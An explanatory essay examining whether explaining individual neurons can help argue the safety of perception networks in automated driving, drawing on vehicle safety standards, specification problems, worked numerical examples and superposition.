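# Can a neural network be judged safe by examining its single parts? The case of perception in automated driving

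## How safety is normally argued, and why perception networks are said to break the method

An automated vehicle relies on perception software to turn readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a description of its surroundings, including the lanes, the objects nearby and whether any of them is a person. Deep neural networks now do much of this work. A training procedure adjusts their millions of numerical weights using labelled example images, so no engineer writes the rules for telling a pedestrian from a signpost. The manufacturer must still argue that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, seems likely to help. Its critics object that nobody can fully write down what recognising a pedestrian involves, that a network does it through a great many small contributions at once, and that explaining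 one neuron therefore does not help an engineer judge the whole network.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a front camera photographs a person stepping off a kerb. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels with three brightness values each, so the detection network receives some 6.2 million numbers and nothing else. Its first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels has 27 weights, one for each number in the patch, and at every position the network calculates

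$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{27}x_{27} + b)$$

where the $x$ values come from the patch, the $w$ values are the weights and $b$ is a constant that training also sets. The result $a$ is an activation, and the unit that calculates it is a neuron. In an image network, researchers usually count one filter, applied across the whole picture, as one neuron, and call its grid of activations a channel. Activations come in degrees: Robohub's *peering into neural networks*, an account of MIT work that recorded single neurons in vision networks, notes that the strength of a neuron's response can vary.

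Filters in the second layer take all of the first layer's channels as input, and each later layer does the same with the layer before it. After dozens of layers, a single activation can depend on a large region of the picture and on nearly every earlier filter. For each of thousands of candidate locations, the last layers of a typical detector produce four numbers that define a box and one raw score $z$ for every class on a list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or road sign. Many networks use the softmax formula, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, to convert the raw scores into shares that add up to one. The software drops duplicate boxes and those that score below a threshold, and passes on the rest.

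*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of problems compiled by engineers at the supplier Bosch, points out that these softmax percentages are not the probability that the network is right. The formula divides 100% among a fixed list of classes, even when the object in view belongs to none of them. When electric scooters appeared, many training datasets had no examples of them, and a detector would generally have labelled their riders as pedestrians.

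The scores can also jump between nearly identical frames. Simon Burton, then a safety expert at Bosch, gives an example in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). A network rates an object in one video frame as 83 per cent pedestrian. In the next frame, which a person could not tell from the first, it rates the same object as 26 per cent pedestrian and 67 per cent road sign. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the network no longer detects the pedestrian. If a softmax produced these figures, the raw score for "road sign" was at least 1.6 below the score for "pedestrian" in the first frame and about 0.9 above it in the second, so the gap moved by at least 2.5. A large change in one late neuron or thousands of tiny changes in the same direction could produce that shift, and the percentages alone cannot distinguish between them.

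The boxes normally go to a tracker, which links detections across frames, and then to a planner, which chooses a path and a speed. In some vehicles the planner is also a trained network. MIT AeroAstro describes such planners as usually black boxes that can leave engineers unable to explain why a car braked for nothing. Missed detections and false alarms both do harm. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), which reports on workshops with the Swedish vehicle industry, uses a camera that detects animals as its running example. A missed animal risks a collision, and a false alarm risks emergency braking and a crash from behind.

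### How engineers assess ordinary vehicle software

Engineers conventionally start from possible harms and work down towards the code. For a car that brakes automatically, they first list hazards, such as failing to brake for a person or braking hard on an empty road. They rate each hazard by how often people are exposed to the situation, how well a driver could still control it, and how severe the injuries would be. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, combines the three ratings into a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development and testing. Functions below A need only normal quality management.

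Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car shall brake for a person in its path". They divide the goal into requirements for modules: the camera software shall report the person from a certain distance, the planner shall request braking within a certain number of milliseconds, and the brake controller shall deliver the pressure. They then divide these requirements among software units, which are small pieces of code with a defined job. Testers write tests for every requirement and record the links, so that an assessor can trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves and any requirement to its tests.

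ISO 26262 also provides for inspecting each unit's code and measuring how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. One demanding measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For example, if a program brakes when the speed exceeds 5 km/h *and* an obstacle lies ahead, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can reverse the decision.

All of this is used in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers call the environment the operational design domain and describe it by characteristics such as road type, weather and time of day. A top-level claim might be that the risk of hitting a pedestrian in daytime city traffic is acceptably low. Claims about the modules and their interaction support that claim, and test reports, inspections and analyses support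 them in turn.

A car can be tested in only a finite number of the unlimited situations it could meet. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that tests mainly support a theory of the device, and that the theory then covers the untested cases. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but because nobody knows how the table was made, the 121st entry could be wrong, and so could any number of others. People trust a pocket calculator after similarly few tests because they also know a general procedure that it carries out. Multiplication has a perfect specification, and there is still no reason to trust the table. Lacking a theory of the device is therefore a separate problem from lacking a specification, and a perception network may have both.

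ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error that crashes the detector. But the network that mistook a pedestrian for a road sign may have run on working hardware and done every multiplication correctly. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. It addresses harm from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse in a system free of faults. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI in road vehicles specifically.

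Abrecht and colleagues describe the causal chain used in ISO 21448. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in some element of the system, the element gives an inadequate output, and this may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of their examples, the trigger is a new kind of stop sign, the insufficiency is that the training data contained nothing like it, the inadequate output is a failure to recognise the sign, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car drives on. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car stops anyway and the inadequate output causes no hazard. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown ones, and requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in use.

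### What a trained network takes away

A network developed under ISO 26262 would probably count as a software unit, as Borg and colleagues assume. Very little of it could then be checked with the standard's unit-level methods, because a reviewer can read source code but cannot usefully read the hundreds of millions of weights that a large network may contain. Their review concludes that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks.

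Structural coverage runs into trouble of another sort. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, a short proposal from the German research institute fortiss, observe that the choice of activation function decides the outcome. With a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code for a neuron contains no branch, and a single test satisfies MC/DC. With the function in the formula above, every neuron contains an if-then-else: either the sum is positive and passes through, or it is negative and becomes zero. A hundred such neurons allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations of branches, more than $10^{30}$, and the authors judge the criterion intractable. (Researchers have since proposed coverage measures designed for neurons.)

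Worden draws a much broader conclusion. He argues that a theory of a large network would be a catalogue of its weights, which people could use only by running the network on the input they cared about. In his view, nobody could deduce from the catalogue any property that holds across a range of inputs, and a passed test would show only that the network passes that test. He considers this a limit in principle, which better engineers could not overcome.

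Both halves of that conclusion are too strong. Testers can draw some conclusions about untested cases without any theory of the network, provided they draw test frames independently and at random from the conditions of use. Three thousand such frames without a miss would put the miss rate below about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies to the average over those conditions, so it gives little assurance about rare and dangerous cases, or about a street that changes after the sample is taken. Abrecht and colleagues stress both difficulties.

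Cheng and colleagues had already proved a general safety property for some networks that suggest motorway manoeuvres from 84 input variables describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. The property was that the network must never suggest a large sideways velocity to the left while another vehicle is on that side. They rewrote each network as a set of linear constraints with some whole-number variables and had a solver search for the worst case. For five networks, the solver found the exact maximum velocity, between about 0.47 and 2.11 metres per second, taking from five seconds to nearly four hours. It ran out of time on the largest network, but proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second. Although the networks had learned from the same data, not all of them could guarantee the property.

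So deduction about a whole network is possible, at least for small ones. It worked here because "a vehicle is on the left" is a condition on named input variables. A camera image has no variable for "pedestrian", so an engineer who wanted to prove that a detector never misses one would first have to specify which arrangements of 6.2 million numbers show a person. The proof also did not require explaining what individual neurons mean, which supports the critics of interpretability.

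### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained network arrives at its outputs. In the simplest method, they collect the images that most activate one neuron and look for what those images share. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) gives the example of a neuron that activates only for pictures of cats, so people are tempted to call it the cat part of the network. Researchers also look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and in circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a step of the calculation.

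Many people expect this work to improve safety. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, states that human operators must be able to interpret machine-learning systems before institutions can safely use them where the stakes are high. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writing about generative AI, argues that developers who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) hope that better understanding will lower the chance of harm from unreliable models in important settings, but they warn that explanations can give an illusion of understanding when they do not match what the model does.

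Cheng and colleagues wrote this hope into a certification scheme for driving. Existing standards require each requirement to be traced to the code that implements it. Since a network has no such code, they proposed tracing individual neurons to features, meaning the conditions under which each neuron activates. The scheme also relied on formal proofs of safety properties and checks on the training data. The neuron tracing was still far off in their own case study, where the visualisation technique they mention achieved only partial understanding. Their proposal is a clear example of the view that the objection attacks.

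The word "component" has two meanings in this debate. Safety engineers usually mean the whole perception network, from its camera input to the list of boxes it outputs. Abrecht and colleagues use it this way when they say that a safety argument has to cover the safety of a component. Interpretability researchers and their critics use it for something within the network. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter from the textbook of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, refers to "neurons or components", for example. A reader who confuses the two meanings could mistake a standard's demand for evidence about components for a demand for evidence about neurons. It is clearer to call the whole network a module and anything picked out within it an internal part.

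### The objection in premises

Put as an argument, the objection runs as follows:

- *Specification premise*: nobody can completely specify the task of perception, that is, state the required output for every input.
- *Holism premise*: the network's behaviour on such a task arises from many internal parts jointly and comes in degrees.
- *Composition premise*: explanations of single internal parts do not add up to a safety-relevant statement about the whole.
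- *Conclusion*: explaining single neurons does not help anyone reason about the safety of the network.

The argument depends mostly on the composition premise. Holism is mainly a reason for believing that premise, since an engineer may learn little from studying a part alone if it acts only together with thousands of others. The specification premise adds a separate problem, which is that even an engineer with a complete account of the mechanism would have no full statement of correct behaviour to compare it with.

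The argument has no single author, and people who hold one of its premises often reject its conclusion. Most support for the specification premise comes from safety engineers. Abrecht and colleagues call an explicit specification of a network's intended properties elusive, and see an advantage in a method that does not require one. Borg and colleagues cite a report prepared for NASA that ranks obtaining a complete set of requirements as the hardest obstacle to certifying adaptive systems. Neither team concludes that examining a network's internals is pointless. The Bosch engineers list incomprehensibility as a safety concern in its own right because it weakens the safety argument and reduces evaluation largely to statistical tests of a black box, so on their account more understanding would be welcome.

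*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the fullest defence of the holism premise. It compares neural networks to the weather and the brain, and argues that researchers should not expect to explain a network neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not trace single molecules. It adds that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the odd cases in which accidents happen. The commentary also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. His remark supports the specification premise better than it supports holism, because a task without simple rules might still have a solution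 with recognisable intermediate steps, such as finding heads and legs.

Some interpretability researchers accept part of the holism premise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether intervening on neurons in a language model had the effects that explanations of those neurons implied. It concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit of analysis and favored studying how groups of neurons act together. The AI Frontiers commentary similarly recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons. Holism about neurons is therefore compatible with many ways of examining a network's internals.

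The CeSIA chapter supports the composition premise by criticising "enumerative safety", the plan of checking every feature in a model for dangerous ones. It argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviour and that a search for risky neurons can miss it. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on loss of control over AI that draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, goes further, arguing that safety is a property of systems and that no disaster has a single root cause. This principle is too broad for the objection, because the perception network is itself only one part of a vehicle, and the vehicle one part of a traffic system, yet safety cases routinely use evidence about the network. A defender of the composition premise therefore has to explain how neurons differ from modules. The obvious answer is that a module has its own interface and requirement, from which engineers can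 reason about the larger system, while training assigns no requirement to a neuron.

### No help, insufficient help, or too little for the cost

"Does not help" can mean several things, and critics of interpretability do not all mean the same one.

The strongest reading is that explaining neurons gives no help at all. Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to it in the talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* He says that explaining a network's decision by the arithmetic behind it is like explaining the war in Ukraine by the interactions of electrons and protons, which is possible in principle but useless. The comparison is persuasive about raw arithmetic, but it does not show that higher-level claims are useless, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to heads. A single case in which an explained neuron led engineers to a real defect would refute the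 strongest reading.

On a weaker reading, neuron explanations help, but no collection of them could support a safety case on its own. The forum post *The limited upside of interpretability* defends a version of this for future general AI. It suggests that the interaction between such a system and its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing predicts the outcome faster than running the system, and that interpretability is therefore unlikely to offer a reliable safety plan that improves on experiment. The argument applies poorly to a pedestrian detector, which anyone can run on a given frame in a fraction of a second. The difficulty there is choosing which frames to test. Still, few people would dispute the weaker reading, since safety engineers do not expect any one kind of evidence to be enough.

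The remaining reading is about cost, and the AI Frontiers commentary argues for it. The commentary calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade and recommends scaling the work down. It cites a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months identifying a group of neurons involved in one task of a 70-billion-parameter language model. Their account fit less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The commentary also reports that Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into more readable features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. None of its cases comes from driving. Whether its conclusion applies there depends on what the same money would achieve if spent on test driving, better data or an independent radar channel,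 and on whether an engineer who knows what a detector's neurons respond to can find dangerous frames that those methods would miss.

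## What it means that a task cannot be fully specified

A complete specification states the required output for every possible input. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the matching safety claim as

$$\forall i \in I:\; M(i) = T(i)$$

where $I$ is the set of all inputs, $M(i)$ is the trained model's output for the input $i$, and $T(i)$ is the output that the specification requires. For a program that multiplies whole numbers, $T$ is one line of arithmetic. For a pedestrian detector, $T$ would have to assign the right list of boxes to every possible camera frame.

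A partial specification demands less. Burton and colleagues use the form of a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

The contract requires the output to have the property $G$ whenever the input meets the assumptions $A$. For example, $A$ could be "it is daylight, and a pedestrian at least 80 pixels tall is in view and no more than half hidden", and $G$ could be "the output contains a pedestrian box within 10 pixels of that person". The contract does not constrain the output on other frames, or any aspect of the output that $G$ does not mention. Since no detector gets every frame right, Burton and colleagues then require only that, when $A$ holds, $G$ holds with a probability above some agreed rate.

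A person can look at almost any single frame and mark the pedestrians, which supplies the value of $T$ for that frame. A labelled dataset is a long list of such values. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that this list cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the network to those same examples. The specification premise is therefore that nobody can write down a rule that gives the answers for frames nobody has looked at, even though most frames have a right answer.

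Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much the lack of a specification limits verification and testing. They judged which of the methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still be usable, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, but with an implementation that people can read, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remained usable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods remained, but only about a quarter of the verification methods. These scores depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of each method, but they suggest that readable internals would be valuable even if nobody specified the task. Salay and Czarnecki argue that someone who could follow the logic of a pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without a specification, because everyone is an expert at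 recognising pedestrians. For example, an engineer could object to a detector that looks for kerbs instead of people without having a formula for $T$.

### Four problems that people call fuzzy

The word "fuzzy", which people often use to explain why perception lacks a full specification, covers at least four different problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

One is that categories have vague boundaries. Someone scooting along with one foot on a bicycle pedal could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and a sharper photograph would not settle the question. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a car in a human world has to use human categories, and they cite evidence that rules capture such categories only partly, so that people also need examples. Developers can deal with a vague boundary by convention, usually in the instructions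 they give to the people who label images. (Fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be true to a degree, is a more formal option.)

A sharply defined category can also appear in more forms than anyone could list, which makes the environment open-ended. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a single road intersection. Describing it for a planner requires the lanes, signs, lights and road users. Describing it for a camera network also requires the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of every object, and at the level of individual pixels the combinations are practically infinite. They conclude that developers can describe the operational design domain only coarsely, in human terms. They advise recording data on real roads in varied conditions, so that the recordings contain details nobody thought to specify.

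Noisy sensor data is a separate problem. Motion blur or a raindrop on the lens removes information about a scene that is definite. A better camera or a second sensor helps with this, but neither would help decide whether a person on a bicycle pedal counts as a cyclist.

Confidence scores also come in degrees, but they describe the network's output, not the street. In an earlier Bosch catalogue, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) note that networks with a softmax output tend to be overconfident. Those that also use the activation function $\max(0, \cdot)$ can give arbitrarily high scores to inputs far from the training data. A detector could therefore be 99 per cent confident about an object unlike anything in its training data and 55 per cent confident about an ordinary pedestrian in good light, so graded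 scores are not evidence that the task itself is a matter of degree.

Willers and colleagues list rare situations, a changing world, sensitivity to noise and unreliable confidence as separate safety concerns. None of their nine concerns is about vague categories, though label quality comes closest.

### Five hard cases

*A person in a wheelchair* is the only one of the five cases in which the category itself is a problem. Defining "pedestrian" as a person on foot leaves wheelchair users out, and a detector trained mostly on standing people may miss them. But the boundary hardly matters for braking, because the car must stop for the person under either label. Developers can define the class to include everyone outside a vehicle, and then check that the dataset contains enough wheelchair users.

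A picture of a person on a bus shelter is clearly not a pedestrian, but a life-size photograph and a real person could, in principle, produce the same 6.2 million numbers in one frame. $T(i)$ would then have to be both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" for the same input, so no complete specification of single frames could exist. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a lidar reading that shows a flat surface or a series of frames in which the figure never moves relative to the shelter.

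A laser scanner does little to distinguish a mannequin from a pedestrian, since the mannequin is solid and has the right shape, but a heat camera might help. The car's correct response depends mainly on where the mannequin is. If it has fallen off a lorry into the lane, the car should avoid it like any large object, and classifying it as a pedestrian does little harm. If it stands in a shop window, emergency braking could cause a rear-end crash.

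If a detector draws a box around a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window, it puts a real person in the wrong place. Deleting the box is not obviously right either, because a driver can sometimes see in the reflection someone who is still hidden round a corner. An output format with only boxes and classes cannot express that a person is present but somewhere other than where they appear.

When legs are visible below a van, any driver would know they belong to a person, but it is unclear what the network should output: a box around the legs, or a box around the whole body with most of it guessed. Burton and colleagues include a requirement that the network detect a pedestrian when a stated percentage of the person is hidden. Whatever percentage the developers choose, someone can be hidden a little more than that, and the contract then doesn't require the network to detect them just before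 they step into the road.

So vague boundaries account for little of the difficulty in these cases. More of it comes from camera frames giving incomplete evidence about a street, and some from outputs that developers have not fully defined.

### The case for the premise

Willers and colleagues state the premise most firmly. They say deep learning is valuable because it can solve "problems which cannot be fully specified", and give the example of pedestrians, whose appearance in the data varies too much for anyone to specify it well enough for a rule-based program always to recognise them. Burton and colleagues say that a precise specification is "often not possible" and that this makes machine learning appealing, since it infers the function from examples. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) make a weaker claim in *Certified Control*, a proposal from MIT and its partners for making automated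 cars verifiable. They say developers use machine learning for perception because no succinct, explicit statement of the relationship between input and output is readily available. That claim allows for a statement that is long, or one that somebody finds later.

The evidence for these claims is mostly historical. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to steer a car from camera images. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, they recall that researchers spent decades designing features for object recognition by hand, with limited success. They also argue that, on a road near their office in New Jersey, a program with hand-written rules could probably follow the clean lane markings on a bridge but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where repeated repairs have left a patchwork of asphalt.

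In a 2018 remark quoted in the AI Frontiers commentary, Geoffrey Hinton argued from that history that because nobody found simple rules for recognising pedestrians, there are none. The inference is reasonable, given how many capable people tried, but it applies only to *simple* rules. Bojarski and colleagues suggest that a large network is in effect an extremely complex system of learned rules. In the notation above, those rules make up $M$, what the network does, and nobody can determine $T$ from them.

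Hinton was also talking about how to recognise a pedestrian, whereas a specification only has to state what the result should be. In most software, people can state the result without knowing how to produce it. For example, someone who knows no sorting methods can specify a sorting program in one sentence (the output contains the same items, in order). Some requirements for perception are also easy to state. Salay and colleagues observe that developers can state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" completely and trace it to the hazards it addresses. Another brief in the CSET series, which uses "specification" to mean telling a system what its designers want, treats choosing the picture tiles that contain a traffic light as relatively easy to describe precisely.

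Such sentences describe the street, but the network's input is an array of pixel values. A second program can check the sorting program by comparing each item with the next, but a program that automatically checked "identify pedestrians" would itself have to recognise pedestrians. The premise is therefore most defensible in the narrow form that nobody can translate the requirement into conditions on the pixels that hold for every frame, and for the poster in a single frame, no such translation exists.

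### One partial specification, worked through

Salay and colleagues accept that perception may be impossible to specify completely and recommend that standards ask for partial specifications wherever possible. Their example is the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. Developers can use this rule to filter out false detections, build it into the training, or check whether the trained model follows it.

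Nine feet is 2.74 metres. In a simple camera model, an object of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears $h = fH/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. With $f = 1200$, a plausible value for a wide front camera, the rule becomes

$$h \le \frac{1200 \times 2.74}{d} \approx \frac{3290}{d}$$

for every box labelled "pedestrian", with $d$ in metres. At 20 metres the limit is about 164 pixels. A four-metre figure on an advertising hoarding would be 240 pixels tall at that distance, so the filter removes it. It would also remove a lamp post that the network had taken for a person.

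Most false detections would satisfy the rule. A road sign 2.5 metres high is within the limit, and so are the mannequin and the life-size poster. More seriously, the rule constrains only the boxes the network outputs, so it cannot catch a missed pedestrian, and a detector that never output any boxes would satisfy it.

The filter can create a dangerous error. Suppose a person 1.8 metres tall stands 18 metres away and appears 120 pixels tall, but the laser beam measuring the distance misses them and hits a wall at 30 metres. The limit for 30 metres is 110 pixels, so the software deletes a correct detection. With these heights, this happens whenever the measured distance is more than about one and a half times the true one. The software would be safer if it treated a violation as a sign that the camera and laser data conflict, and kept the box until it had resolved the conflict.

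Rules about consistency over time catch different failures. At 30 frames per second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres between frames. It is therefore reasonable to require a detector that reports a pedestrian in one frame to report one in nearly the same place in the next, unless the person has left the picture or gone behind something. The network in Simon Burton's example, which switched from "pedestrian" to "road sign" between two indistinguishable frames, breaks this rule, and a program could detect the switch without knowing which answer was right. The rule does not catch a pedestrian whom the network misses in every frame. The exception is also hard to check, because deciding whether someone has gone behind a van is itself a perception task.

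To rule out the silent detector, developers need a requirement that refers to what is actually in the scene. For their pedestrian case study, Burton and colleagues list maximum rates of missed and false detections per frame, along with limits on how far a box may deviate from the true position. These requirements are precise once someone has filled in the numbers, but they don't define a pedestrian, which the labellers decide frame by frame. Willers and colleagues warn that common measures of such rates treat missing a pedestrian 500 metres away from a car doing 30 km/h the same as missing one directly in front of it.

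### Requirements taken from human eyesight

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) derive requirements from human judgement without asking anyone to define the object. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either.

They first built a scale for the size of a change, based on existing measures of image quality. A change scores 0 if people cannot see it or if it improves the picture, and close to 1 if it destroys nearly all the visual information. They then altered photographs in eight ways, including artificial frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness. About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and had to choose between "car" and "not car". The main dataset had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each type of alteration, and five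 people judged every image. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

Next, the researchers sorted the pairs by the size of the change and looked for where people began to do significantly worse. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers as for the originals up to 0.91. The first requirement is therefore that a network's accuracy on frosted images must be no lower than on the originals for changes up to 0.84. The second is that, up to 0.91, its answers must stay the same as often as they do under the slightest changes. This second requirement can be checked without correct labels for the test images.

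Hu and colleagues tested 13 pre-trained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Frost lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, only from 99.57 to 99.07 per cent, but this more than doubled its error rate. The same frost did not significantly impair people who had a fifth of a second to look. The two requirements also exposed different weaknesses. One classifier ranked second out of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for keeping the answers it gave on the originals.

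The result is good evidence that engineers can write checkable requirements for a category they cannot define, but weaker evidence about cars on the road. The classifiers only had to decide whether a photograph contained a car. They did not have to detect pedestrians or draw boxes around objects, and the method excludes changes over time. The thresholds are also specific to one set of images. For a second dataset with very low resolution, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The classifiers had not trained on images covering the whole range that people tolerate, so better training might close the gap, but the paper leaves this for future work.

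A more basic limit is that each requirement compares a network only with itself, so a poor network can satisfy it. In the paper's toy example, a network recognises one of three original images and a third of the altered ones, yet satisfies the accuracy requirement. A detector that misses wheelchair users equally often in sun and in frost would also pass. The requirements are also averages, so a network can meet them even if it always fails on one kind of image.

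### A definite goal for the vehicle

None of these partial specifications amounts to $T$, and the specification premise still holds in its narrow form. But that premise concerns recognition, while the safety goal concerns the vehicle. Jackson and colleagues show how much the two can differ. In their scheme, the driving software must support its proposal to continue ahead with selected lidar readings, which a small separate program (a runtime monitor) checks. Each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocks the line from the scanner to the point where the light bounced back. If enough such lines cover the cross-section of the path ahead, the path contains no obstacle above a certain size.

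For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake after half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 21 metres to stop. The goal is then that no solid object wider than, say, 10 centimetres lies in the car's path within 21 metres. At that distance, 10 centimetres span an angle of about 0.27 degrees, so neighbouring laser beams have to be closer together than that. Under this goal, which does not use the word "pedestrian", the wheelchair user and the fallen mannequin both count as obstacles, and the poster beside the road does not.

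Recognition is still necessary. Jackson and colleagues mention snow, where a scanner also receives reflections from the flakes, and something has to select the readings that matter. The stated goal also covers only what is already in the path. A person at the kerb, unlike a post, may step out, and a car that treated both alike would either brake for posts or pass people too fast. For the legs below the van, developers could add another definite rule, that the car must pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for anyone who emerges. This rule needs no detector that recognises legs, but the car would have to drive very slowly along every street with parked vans. Avoiding that is one reason to want a network that recognises people.

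## What it means that a network's behaviour is holistic

The specification premise is about the task, while the holism premise is about the network. People who call a network's behaviour holistic may have any of four claims in mind:

- *Spread*: the information about one thing, such as a pedestrian, lies in the activations of many neurons.
- *Polysemanticity*: one neuron responds to several unrelated things.
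- *Interaction*: a neuron's effect on the output depends on what other neurons are doing.
- *Cue weighing*: a decision rests on many pieces of evidence at once, each of which counts for a little.

Either claim can be true without the other. If ten neurons respond to pedestrians and nothing else, the information is spread across them, but each neuron has a single meaning. If one neuron responds to both postboxes and prams, and no other neuron responds to either, that neuron is polysemantic although the information is not spread. Later layers then receive no signal that distinguishes a postbox from a pram.

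As an example of interaction, suppose a "car" neuron calculates $\max(0,\; \text{wheels} + \text{windows} - 1)$ from two neurons that output 0 or 1. Switching on "wheels" raises the result from 0 to 1 if "windows" is 1, but changes nothing if "windows" is 0. The effect of one neuron depends entirely on the other, but the formula is still easy to read as "wheels and windows".

Suppose a detector adds 0.5 to its score for a head, 0.3 for legs and 0.2 for arms. The score is graded and depends on several cues, but each cue adds the same amount regardless of the others. The cues do interact once the software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, adding legs is enough for a detection when a head is visible, but not when only arms are. An engineer could understand both this detector and the car neuron at a glance, so neither interaction nor gradedness by itself makes a network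 hard to understand. The difficulty starts when the neurons in such formulas have no clear meaning of their own.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and measure their activations as differences from the average, so that they can be negative. A person produces the activations (0.6, 0.8) and a pole produces (0.8, −0.6). Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it responds more strongly to poles and would probably label it a pole detector. The next layer calculates

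$$s = 0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2$$

For a person, this readout gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For a pole, it gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The network separates the two perfectly, even though more than a third of the person's score comes from the supposed pole detector. If both objects are in view and their activations add up to (1.4, 0.2), the score is still 1.

Removing neurons one at a time would also mislead. Both neurons carry information about both objects, but neuron 1 looks unnecessary under this test. With neuron 1 fixed at zero, the person scores 0.64 and the pole −0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer for both. With neuron 2 fixed at zero instead, the person scores 0.36, which is lower than the pole's 0.48.

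This tiny network has spread and polysemanticity but no interaction, because each neuron adds to $s$ in proportion to its own activation. It also contains two clean units, the direction $0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2$, which responds only to people, and the direction $0.8\,n_1 - 0.6\,n_2$, which responds only to poles.

This fails when a third object is added. If a litter bin produces (1, 0), the person readout gives 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies the bin as a person. A more complex readout would not help, because (1, 0) is exactly 0.6 times the person's activations plus 0.8 times the pole's. Every later layer therefore receives the same input from the bin as from a faint person next to a slightly less faint pole. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other, and a linear readout can pick out a feature without disturbance only if the other features are at right angles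 to it. Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and they call the unwanted 0.6 interference. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms in its title. With only the person and the pole, both neurons were polysemantic, but there was no superposition because the layer had as many neurons as features.

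Interference shrinks in wider layers. In a layer of 256 neurons, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, so the bin would shift the person's score by about 0.06 instead of 0.6. With so little overlap, many more than 256 features can share the layer. But small shifts add up, and if 64 unrelated features were active at full strength, they would typically shift the score by $\sqrt{64} \times 0.06$, or about 0.5, in one direction or the other. On these assumptions, a crowded street would be harder than an empty road because it would activate more features at once.

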